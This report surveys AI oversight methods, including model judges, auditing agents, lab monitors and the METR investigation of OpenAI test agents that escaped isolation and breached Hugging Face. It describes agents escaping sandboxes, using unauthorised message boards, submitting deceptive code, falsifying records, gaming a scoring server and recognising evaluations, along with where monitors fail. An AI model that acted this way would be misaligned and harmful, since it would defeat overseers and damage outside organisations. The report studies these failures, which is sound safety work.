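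High agreement isn't necessary for an accurate ranking either. In another of their tests, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random preserved the MMLU ranking almost perfectly. A judge distorts a ranking when it is more generous to some models than to others.

In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers to 413 questions about European business decisions, with two experts grading each answer. DeepSeek v4-Pro then graded the same answers. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. DeepSeek's rankings matched those of individual experts better (0.47 to 0.51) than the experts' rankings matched each other (0.34 to 0.43).

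Yet the judge raised the best model's average grade from 4.14 to 4.54 out of 5 and lowered the worst model's from 3.04 to 2.72. The six models stayed in the same order, probably because their grades were far enough apart. A company that required a minimum grade before using a model could still have made the wrong decision. These results come from only one judge, and others might not exaggerate the differences in the same way.

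### Correcting the judge's average

A study can measure a judge's average error on a small sample and subtract it. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023. Let s be the expert's score for an item and j the judge's score, each 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The judge alone scores N items. Experts and the judge both score another n items. All the items are a random selection from the same work. The estimate of the true average is

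average of j over the N items + average of (s − j) over the n items

Suppose a model judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, which experts also grade, the judge passes 154 (77%) and the experts pass 140 (70%). The judge's pass rate is seven points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 73%.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average if someone repeated the study many times with new random samples. Writing E for the long-run average, the two parts add up to

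E(j) + E(s) − E(j) = E(s)

so the judge's error cancels, whatever its cause. Nobody has to know whether it came from length, position or something else.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single study. Its variance measures how much it would change from one random sample to another:

Var(j)/N + Var(s − j)/n

Adding judge scores can make Var(j)/N arbitrarily small, but only more human labels reduce the other term, which depends on how much the judge's error varies from item to item. If the judge in the example passed 20 answers that experts failed and failed six that experts passed, the 95% margin of error is about 5.0 points, compared with 6.4 points using the 200 expert labels alone.

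If the judge is poor enough, the correction adds more noise than it removes. A weight λ prevents this:

average of s over the n items + λ × (average of j over the N items − average of j over the n items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With unlimited judge scores, the variance is

[Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, j) + λ² Var(j)]/n

where Cov(s, j), the covariance, measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(s, j)/Var(j), and it is then

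(1 − ρ²) × Var(s)/n

Here ρ is the correlation between s and j, which is 1 if the judge tracks the experts perfectly and 0 if its scores don't help predict theirs. The average of n expert labels without a judge would have a variance of Var(s)/n. With unlimited judge scores, n expert labels therefore give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without the judge.

Suppose a study would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge. With a judge that has a correlation of 0.7 with the experts, it needs 1,000 × (1 − 0.49) = 510, and with a correlation of 0.9 it needs 190. These correlations are hard to reach. If half the answers are correct, and the judge is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect ones, a correlation of 0.7 requires 85% agreement and a correlation of 0.9 requires 95%. When most answers are correct, the same agreement gives a lower correlation. The judge in the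 200-label example agreed with the experts 87% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.68.

### The factor-of-two theorem

Judges are most useful for evaluating new models, but a new model may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues worked out what this does to the savings. Let b be the share of items the model gets right, and let a be the share on which the judge's score matches the true score. Their theorem says that

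if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

so 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2. They also prove that no unbiased method can have a lower variance than the weighted correction, given right-or-wrong scores and the same random samples. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, therefore, no such method can save more than half the labels, even with unlimited judge scores.

For example, suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge with the same accuracy makes 50 mistakes in grading them. The judge is most informative if all 50 mistakes are false alarms. It then flags 100 answers, half of them wrong, so ρ² is 0.47 and each human label is worth about 1.9 labels used without the judge. If some of the mistakes are wrong answers it failed to flag, the judge is less informative. A judge that passed every answer would also be right 95% of the time, but it would save no labels.

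The limit on how much the judge can help is lower for the models in the ranking example, which correctly answered every question the judge got right. On yes-or-no questions, each human label used with the judge is then worth at most 1.125 labels used without it, so the judge saves at most 11% of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues tested how much model judges could reduce the need for human labels in practice. On MMLU, adding a judge was equivalent to less than doubling the number of human labels in every pairing of judge and model, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7b. The gain was often far below a factor of two, even when GPT-4 judged a weaker model such as Llama3-70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 judging six models, the gain came close to two in some cases but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped a little. With probabilities,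 the gain from Llama3.1-405B slightly exceeded two when it judged Llama3-70B, which was about 5% less accurate, but stayed below two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, so it will still apply to better judges if the models they judge improve as quickly.

### Where the limit does not apply

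A judge can be more accurate than the model it grades when checking an answer is easier than producing one, which Leike and colleagues assumed in 2018 was true of many tasks. The ceiling rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Reference solutions and program tests can give a judge this advantage, as the maths trials with GPT-4 suggest. Experts have to write them, but only once per question, however many models answer it.

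The theorem also covers only unbiased estimates. A study with very few labels may do better by accepting a small bias to reduce random variation. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error, which counts both bias and random variation, by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were fewest. A 30% reduction is roughly what 40% more labels would achieve, so the method reduces the human work, but not by an order of magnitude. If the range is wrong, having the judge score more items does not remove the bias.

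Most importantly for oversight, the theorem limits how much a judge can help measure averages, such as how often a model fails, but not how well an assistant can find a particular fault, as CriticGPT did when it pointed people to bugs they had missed.

### How many human reviews, and where to spend them

Many studies collect some human labels, check that the judge agrees with them, and then report the judge's scores alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping the labels in the final estimate and deciding in advance how many to collect. If a study would need n* labels without a judge, and the judge scores N items in total, the number of human reviews it needs is

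N × (1 − ρ²) ÷ (N/n* − ρ²)

For a study that would otherwise need 1,000 labels, this gives the following numbers, rounded up:

| Correlation | 2,000 judge scores | 10,000 judge scores | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 858 | 770 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 676 | 537 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 320 | 207 | 190 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand judge scores. After that, further improvement requires a better judge or more experts. Researchers have to estimate the correlation between judge and expert scores from a pilot study with its own labels. If the pilot overestimates it, the main study will have too few expert reviews.

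Human reviews help more where the judge is less reliable. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect, depending on the aspect they rated. In one of Kim's examples, the judge scores two groups of 500 items, with ρ² at 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The smallest plan that matches the precision of 200 human labels takes 94 reviews, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Putting 150 reviews in the first group and 45 in the second gives the same precision but more than doubles the total. Compared with reviewing both groups at the same rate, the best plan saved at most 13% in Kim's calculations, and about 2% when the judge's reliability differed only moderately between groups. An organisation that doesn't know where its judge is weak therefore loses little by reviewing everything at the same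 rate.

These plans assume that the labelled items resemble the items the judge scores alone. Often they don't, because a company labels one set and reuses it for later models with different success rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that prediction-powered inference can then be biased. They use an older correction from medical testing:

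true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge passes and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, a judge's pass rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate of 50%, and one of 84% to a true rate of 90%. Uncorrected scores would make a 40-point difference look like 24 points. The correction still works when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, provided that q₁ and q₀ stay the same. They might not stay the same if a new model's mistakes are harder to spot.

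To make good use of the human labels, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers. They then label more of whichever kind the judge gets wrong more often, taking into account how many answers it passes overall.

Human labels alone may give a better estimate than the same labels combined with a model judge. In tests on Chatbot Arena with seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, using the labels to correct the judge's scores always gave an estimate with a higher variance than the labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right more than about 85% of the time to help at all. The weighted version of prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because it can give a poor judge no weight. It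 is the safer choice when people can label a random sample of the work being judged, while Lee and colleagues' correction is better suited to reusing old labels.

Some studies only need to know whether a failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn a limit on true failures into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags, then tighten it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. If a judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers, a 5% failure rate leads it to flag

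0.10 + (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 14%

of answers. A model that never failed would still have 10% of its answers flagged, so the test has to detect a difference of four points. If the 10% comes from 100 labelled good answers, its margin of error is about six points. Under Feng and colleagues' rule, that uncertainty alone would usually stop the study from approving even a perfect model. About 60 human reviews with no failures would have been enough without the judge.

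### Showing that failures are rare

The figure of 60 comes from a simple rule. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no failures is (1 − p)^n. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 20 ÷ (−ln(1 − p)). Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, and −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small, about 3/p clean reviews are enough.

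| Failure rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Hours at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |

The number of reviews needed does not depend on how many outputs the model produces. The 100 reviewers in the earlier coverage example, each working 30 hours a week, would need five weeks to do the reviews in the last row. If they found one failure, ruling out a failure rate of p would take about 4.7/p reviews instead of 3/p. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 70%, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes nearly 4,300 clean reviews.

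A judge can be very good at finding rare failures and still do little to reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate the failure rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are failures, and a judge flags 90% of the failures and 1% of the good outputs. This judge is right 99% of the time and flags 1,089 outputs. By reviewing only those, people would find 90 of the 100 failures with about 1% of the work of reviewing everything. But because most of the flags are false alarms, ρ² is only about 0.07, so using the judge to help estimate the failure rate from a random sample would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 7%.

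The other ten failures are among the almost 99,000 outputs that the judge passed. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those are failures, people would still have to review about 3,000 of them and find no failures. Reviewers are more likely to find none because the judge has removed most of the failures, but the sample has to be as large as it would be without a judge.

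## Assistants that search for failures and read agent records

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. An AI system can instead search for failures and let people examine what it finds. This approach suits overseeing a whole system better than reviewing single answers. Overseeing a coding system, for example, requires understanding how it behaves across all its work, what it might do in situations that have not come up yet, and why, rather than only judging whether one pull request is sound.

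### Finding a failure and confirming it

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI models, starts from the premise that failures are harder to find than to confirm. For example, it may take a long search to find a request that leads a coding assistant to put malware in a user's program, but checking for the malware is much easier once someone has the request and the program.

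When an assistant searches for failures, the time a person needs to review the results depends on how many suspected failures it returns, not on how long the search was. Suppose it tries 100,000 requests and returns 40 suspected failures. A person who spends ten minutes on each will finish in under seven hours. Reading all 100,000 replies at a minute each would take about 1,670 hours.

If a program can confirm failures, developers can also use it to train the assistant, by rewarding it for each real failure it finds. Transluce thinks such training is necessary because general chatbots will be better than people at oversight only when they are better than people at most things, which would be too late. Chatbots may also be better at doing a task than at helping someone oversee it. A model trained heavily on one oversight task could surpass them at that task. Groups that don't build frontier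 models could train such assistants too, and would not have a developer's conflict of interest.

Easy confirmation helps only with the failures that the search finds. If the search finds none, the system may be safe, or the assistant may have looked in the wrong places.

### Two assistants trained this way

Transluce's first example is an assistant that tries to elicit a specified behaviour, such as giving advice that would predictably harm the user. The assistant writes a prompt, the model being tested replies, and a model judge scores whether the reply is harmful advice that is also realistic and unexpected. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write prompts that score higher. If the reply didn't have to be realistic and unexpected, the assistant could score well just by asking for bad advice.

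The searches covered more than 40 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They found replies involving self-harm, invented facts, anger at the user and encouragement of delusions. People still had to define each behaviour, which Transluce says takes careful thought. The scores also reflect any biases the judge has.

The second example is an assistant that describes neurons. A neuron is a unit inside a model that responds, or fires, more strongly to some inputs than to others. Llama-3.1 70B has about 2.3 million of them, far too many for people to describe by hand. The assistant receives records of when a neuron fired and proposes descriptions, for instance that it fires on dates. Another model uses each description to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on different texts, and the description's score is how well those predictions match the real firing. The best descriptions become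 training data for a model that specialises in describing neurons.

The describer, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-4, which is probably about ten times larger. Transluce treats this as direct evidence that skill at oversight can be separated from general ability. The descriptions also helped its researchers investigate why many models rank 9.11 as larger than 9.8.

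The result is encouraging, but this task has unusually good ground truth. Every neuron's real firing pattern is easy to obtain, so nobody has to judge whether a description sounds right. The describer can still raise its score by writing descriptions that suit the predicting model, and Transluce thinks this probably happens. But when its researchers compared and spot-checked descriptions written by people and by models, the higher-scoring ones did seem better.

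### What happened, what could happen, and why

Transluce sorts oversight tasks by three questions and by the kind of data that could answer them.

| | Behaviour | Internal activity | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Read the records of agents' work | Describe what makes a neuron fire | Find examples on a given subject |
| What could happen? | Search for prompts that produce a behaviour | Search for inputs that produce an internal state | Search for training sets that would produce a behaviour |
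| Why? | Change part of a prompt and see whether the behaviour changes | Trace which internal features led to an output | Trace a behaviour to the examples that taught it |

Claims about what could happen are the easiest to confirm, because the search produces an example that a person can look at. A proposed cause can be tested by changing it and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

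The question of what happened is harder to answer. One collection of agent records can hold 400 million tokens, and a summary of it may be accurate in every sentence but still omit the most important event. Transluce compares summaries, since a second one that mentions the missing event should be judged better. The second summary acts like an opponent in a debate, and as in a debate, the method fails if neither side mentions the event.

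Docent, Transluce's tool for reading agent records, helps people turn a vague worry, such as whether an agent is reward hacking, into a question precise enough to answer with evidence. It does this by showing them examples and asking them questions. Transluce proposes judging such assistants by whether people can correctly answer questions about the overseen system after using them.

Researchers who replied to the argument online liked the programme but doubted that findings are always easy to confirm. Some reward hacks can fool expert programmers, and it is hard to show that a model is deliberately doing poor work on safety research. Transluce hopes that such cases can be broken down into simpler ones that someone can verify. Decomposition relies on the same hope, and both can fail if the simpler cases leave out the part that matters.

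Another objection is that a model penalised in training whenever an assistant catches it may learn to avoid being caught, even by an assistant that grades better than people do. Using the assistants only for audits after training gives the model less chance to learn this, but then they can't help prevent the misbehaviour. A further objection in the replies is that the argument seems to assume the model isn't trying to deceive its overseers. Transluce expects a strong enough overseer to catch a deceptive model, and thinks small specialised overseers are less likely to develop unexpected aims of their own. Neither side offered an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

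### Agents that audit models

Auditing agents search for failures and do the first round of confirmation. Anthropic described three in July 2025 and tested them on models with planted problems, so it knew what they should find. The first investigates a model freely, by talking to it and examining its internal activity, and then reports what is wrong with it. On a model trained to have a hidden goal, a single investigation found the goal 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. The second agent writes tests for a behaviour a person names. The third holds many varied conversations with a model and looks for anything strange. It found seven of ten planted behaviours.

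Petri, which Anthropic released publicly in October 2025, makes the conversational approach available to other researchers. An audit runs as follows:

1. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore.
2. An auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use. It can go back and try a different line.
3. A model judge scores the conversation for problems such as deception or flattery.
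4. People read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic's first trial tested 14 models with 111 instructions. In some scenarios, models tried to report harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. A person reading that conversation would see the mistake at once, but few people would have thought to test for it.

Bloom, from December 2025, measures how often one named behaviour occurs. It works out what the behaviour involves from a description and examples, devises scenarios, runs them and scores the results. It distinguished nine of ten models with planted behaviours from an ordinary model. The tenth had been made to promote itself, but people found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. The best judge's scores agreed well with human scores on 40 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but 40 conversations are too few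 to show how the judge handles rare or subtle cases.

These detection rates apply to problems like the planted ones. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it may pass any of these audits. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that models are getting better at recognising evaluations and changing their behaviour in response. It reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. The second version of Petri, released in January 2026, filters out unrealistic-looking moves by the auditor to try to make tests harder to recognise. This may help for a while, but a more capable model may notice clues that the filter misses.

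### Monitors inside AI companies

Records of real work avoid part of this problem, because the agent was not being tested when it produced them. AI companies now have models read the records of the agents they use internally. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, OpenAI says its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes.

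A half-hour delay matters little for code that someone can still withdraw, but it matters more when an agent has deleted data or acted on an outside system. Help Net Security notes that a risk score may arrive after colleagues have reviewed or merged the code.

People review very little of this activity. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research compiled the companies' voluntary statements. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. After more automated filtering and summarising, people review about 50, which is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Help Net Security puts the number at roughly thirty summaries a week. Pistillo and colleagues infer that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs for review. The companies count different things, so these figures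 don't show which one checks more carefully.

A tiny share is not alarming in itself, since most of what agents do is routine. But reviewers who read 50 transcripts chosen from the flagged ones learn nothing about what the monitors missed. Suppose they took 50 random transcripts a week from those the monitors had passed, and found nothing wrong for a year. They could rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 870. With at least 50 million transcripts a week, that would still allow more than 50,000 bad ones each week. As with human reviewers, planting known errors is a more practical way to measure what monitors miss.

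*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) appears to be the analysis by University of Oxford and SaferAI researchers that Help Net Security reported on. It describes a typical laboratory, pieced together from public documents. The laboratory's monitor has access to an agent's full conversation, including its written reasoning and the results of its actions. Both staff and outsiders try to defeat the monitor, which does not cover some traffic from unusual or local set-ups. The laboratory also recognises that the monitor and the agent might collude, since both are frontier models of a similar design.

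The researchers also identify weaknesses that build up slowly. A monitor may keep judging a new model by the old one's normal behavior until someone updates its rules. People tend to cut rules that never flag a real problem. Code reviewers usually read the agent's own explanation first and are inclined to accept it. The researchers relied on public descriptions of how things should work, so they identified where oversight could weaken but didn't measure how often it does.

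### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left the environment meant to isolate them. They coordinated on a message board they had no permission to create and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident tested whether monitoring could catch such behaviour in time and whether investigators could reconstruct it afterwards.

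OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation and an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed the evaluations two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

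The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. But detection had worked in June, when someone looked at the alert, identified its source and let the run continue. A better search tool would have helped only if it had also shown someone with the authority to stop the activity why it was dangerous.

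OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research runs like these. The monitoring covered 99.9% of coding traffic but gave little information about the part of the company where the agents were misbehaving. OpenAI has since extended it to training and evaluation runs, and aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools.

OpenAI says its current system would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it developed the system after learning what the agents had done. The new rules for responding may matter as much as the detection. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the uncertainty on 27 June would have been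 a reason to stop the run.

### How investigators read the record

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their methods and findings. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

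Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 68,000 hours to read them all, or 34 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used free credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000.

Much of the analysis followed the same sequence:

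1. The investigators chose a behaviour to look for, such as taking part in the attack, deceiving people or trying to warn someone. They ran twelve such searches.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections. It listed relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, sometimes having further agents read whole transcripts. It then wrote up its conclusions.
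4. The investigators read selected passages and messages themselves, and checked what they could.

One search found about 700 participants in the attack among the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. Another found no agents that tried to alert people, though between three and six briefly considered it. No human team could have done either search across the whole record in the time available.

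The AI then produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For several of the searches, including those on agents' joint projects and team structures, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis. METR says the investigators had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

### How they checked it

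The most useful check was whether the record was complete, and most of the activity was clearly missing. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 selected transcripts. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript each one came from. It found transcripts for only three of the 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six, then traced about 25% of a larger sample.

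OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. On a new sample of 100 messages, the agent found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. METR estimates that the final set contains a little over 90% of the activity on the board, with the rest missing because some transcripts have gaps or end early. Checking a sample of 100 messages had changed the evidence available to the investigation. The first result also shows that the AI doing the check could miss half of what was there to find.

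Timing was easier to verify. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so analysis agents estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. When the investigators hid known times and estimated them, the median error was about 12 seconds. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the exact times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. Where a transcript had few clock readings, an estimate could be wrong by hours.

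Nobody had verified answers about the agents' motives or what their messages meant. The investigators could check a quotation against its source, but to understand it they often needed to read long stretches of context, which they didn't have time to do.

### What remained uncertain

METR reports several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. An early search for deception missed cases in which agents had falsified small parts of their own records. A later search found at least 96 such cases, in about 7% of the transcripts, but also missed some that the investigators already knew about.

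GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look innocent. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. Both agents ran on the same model, so they had the same weakness.

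About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but says the investigators might not have noticed if it had. A different developer's model would have been a useful comparison, but it would have needed access to confidential records.

The METR and OpenAI reports also differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI also says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found small falsified passages in the transcripts it received. The two statements may refer to different logs or different kinds of manipulation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither report settles the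 question.

METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and written better reports. It is also less confident in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler incidents that people could investigate by hand. But people alone could not have produced a comparable account in six days.

Some of the uncertainty came from how the investigation was arranged and reported. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. METR disclosed that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the forum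 version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called for the kind of access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs taught the agents this behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

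## AI systems that do research on oversight

The assistants described so far apply oversight methods devised by a small number of people. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* cites an estimate that about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025. Only some of them study oversight. If AI systems could do this research, the supply of new methods would depend less on hiring and more on computing power. Anthropic researchers tested this idea in two experiments in 2026.

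### Weak-to-strong supervision

The first experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a more capable model on the judgments of a less capable one. It stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. A small model, the weak teacher, labels a set of examples and gets many wrong. A larger model, the strong student, then learns from those labels. If the student copies the teacher's mistakes, it ends up no better than the teacher. But the student may already have learned a lot about the subject, and imperfect labels can be enough to convey the task. It may then get examples right that the teacher got wrong.

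The usual score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(trained student − weak teacher) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

The strong ceiling is the score the same student gets when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student trained by that teacher scores 75, and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 0.75. A fraction of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

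As in sandwiching experiments, researchers need tasks with known answers, here both to measure accuracy and to train the model that sets the ceiling.

### Nine copies of Claude

In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a student model with 4 billion parameters using a teacher with 0.5 billion. The student's main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better.

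Each copy had its own workspace for writing code and training models, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and storage for exchanging code. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server for scoring, because the workspaces contained no correct labels. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. The researchers did not prescribe a workflow, because agents in earlier trials did better when they could test an idea with little compute before committing to a full training run.

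Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison is uneven because the two researchers would have worked only about 112 hours at eight hours a day, and because they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

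One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on different kinds of examples. It combines the teacher's label with the student's guess, giving more weight to whichever is probably more reliable, and trains the student on the result. It then updates its estimates using the improved student and repeats.

The team also tried two of the methods on tasks the agents had not optimised for, checking answers to maths problems and checking code. They let themselves adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, where the student's guesses it relied on were much less accurate.

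A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system was less successful. The half-point improvement could have been due to chance. Wen and colleagues suspect the cause was their set-up, in which the model chose between two replies without reasoning first. According to the company's summary, this trial used the most effective method, but the research post identifies the method as the one that scored 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the best method would work in production.

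### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it had the student ignore the teacher and choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped programs by the model that had probably written them and predicted which groups contained more errors.

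The scoring server leaked correct labels. An agent could submit its predictions twice, changing only one, and learn the correct label for that example from which version scored higher. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. They also trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.

The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks. But unlimited submissions still let the agents use the test questions to guide their search, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The results on maths and code are better evidence that the best method works.

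### Ten known failures

The second experiment dealt with a more practical problem, which was to retrain a model so that it stops misbehaving in a known way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that public tests can measure. They included deception, invented claims, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, the work ran as follows:

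1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. The agents used approved methods to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
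5. A separate program scored the trained model and the agents shared the results. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. With two tests, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gives a geometric mean of 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 25%. The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one test alone.

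For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on another test that the agents never saw. The selected methods also did better in almost all the Petri audits, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports in an appendix that retraining made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The models still passed the check on general ability, because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

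### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. All had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each participant had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then implemented the ideas and tested them the same way as the agents' methods. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the participants received $150 an hour.

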